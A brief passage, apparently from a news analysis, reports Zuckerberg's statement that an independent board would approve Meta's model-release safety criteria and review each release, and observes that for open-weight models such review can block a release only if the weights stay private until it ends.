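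Zuckerberg also said an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. For an open-weight model, that review can prevent a release only if the weights stay private until the board finishes.
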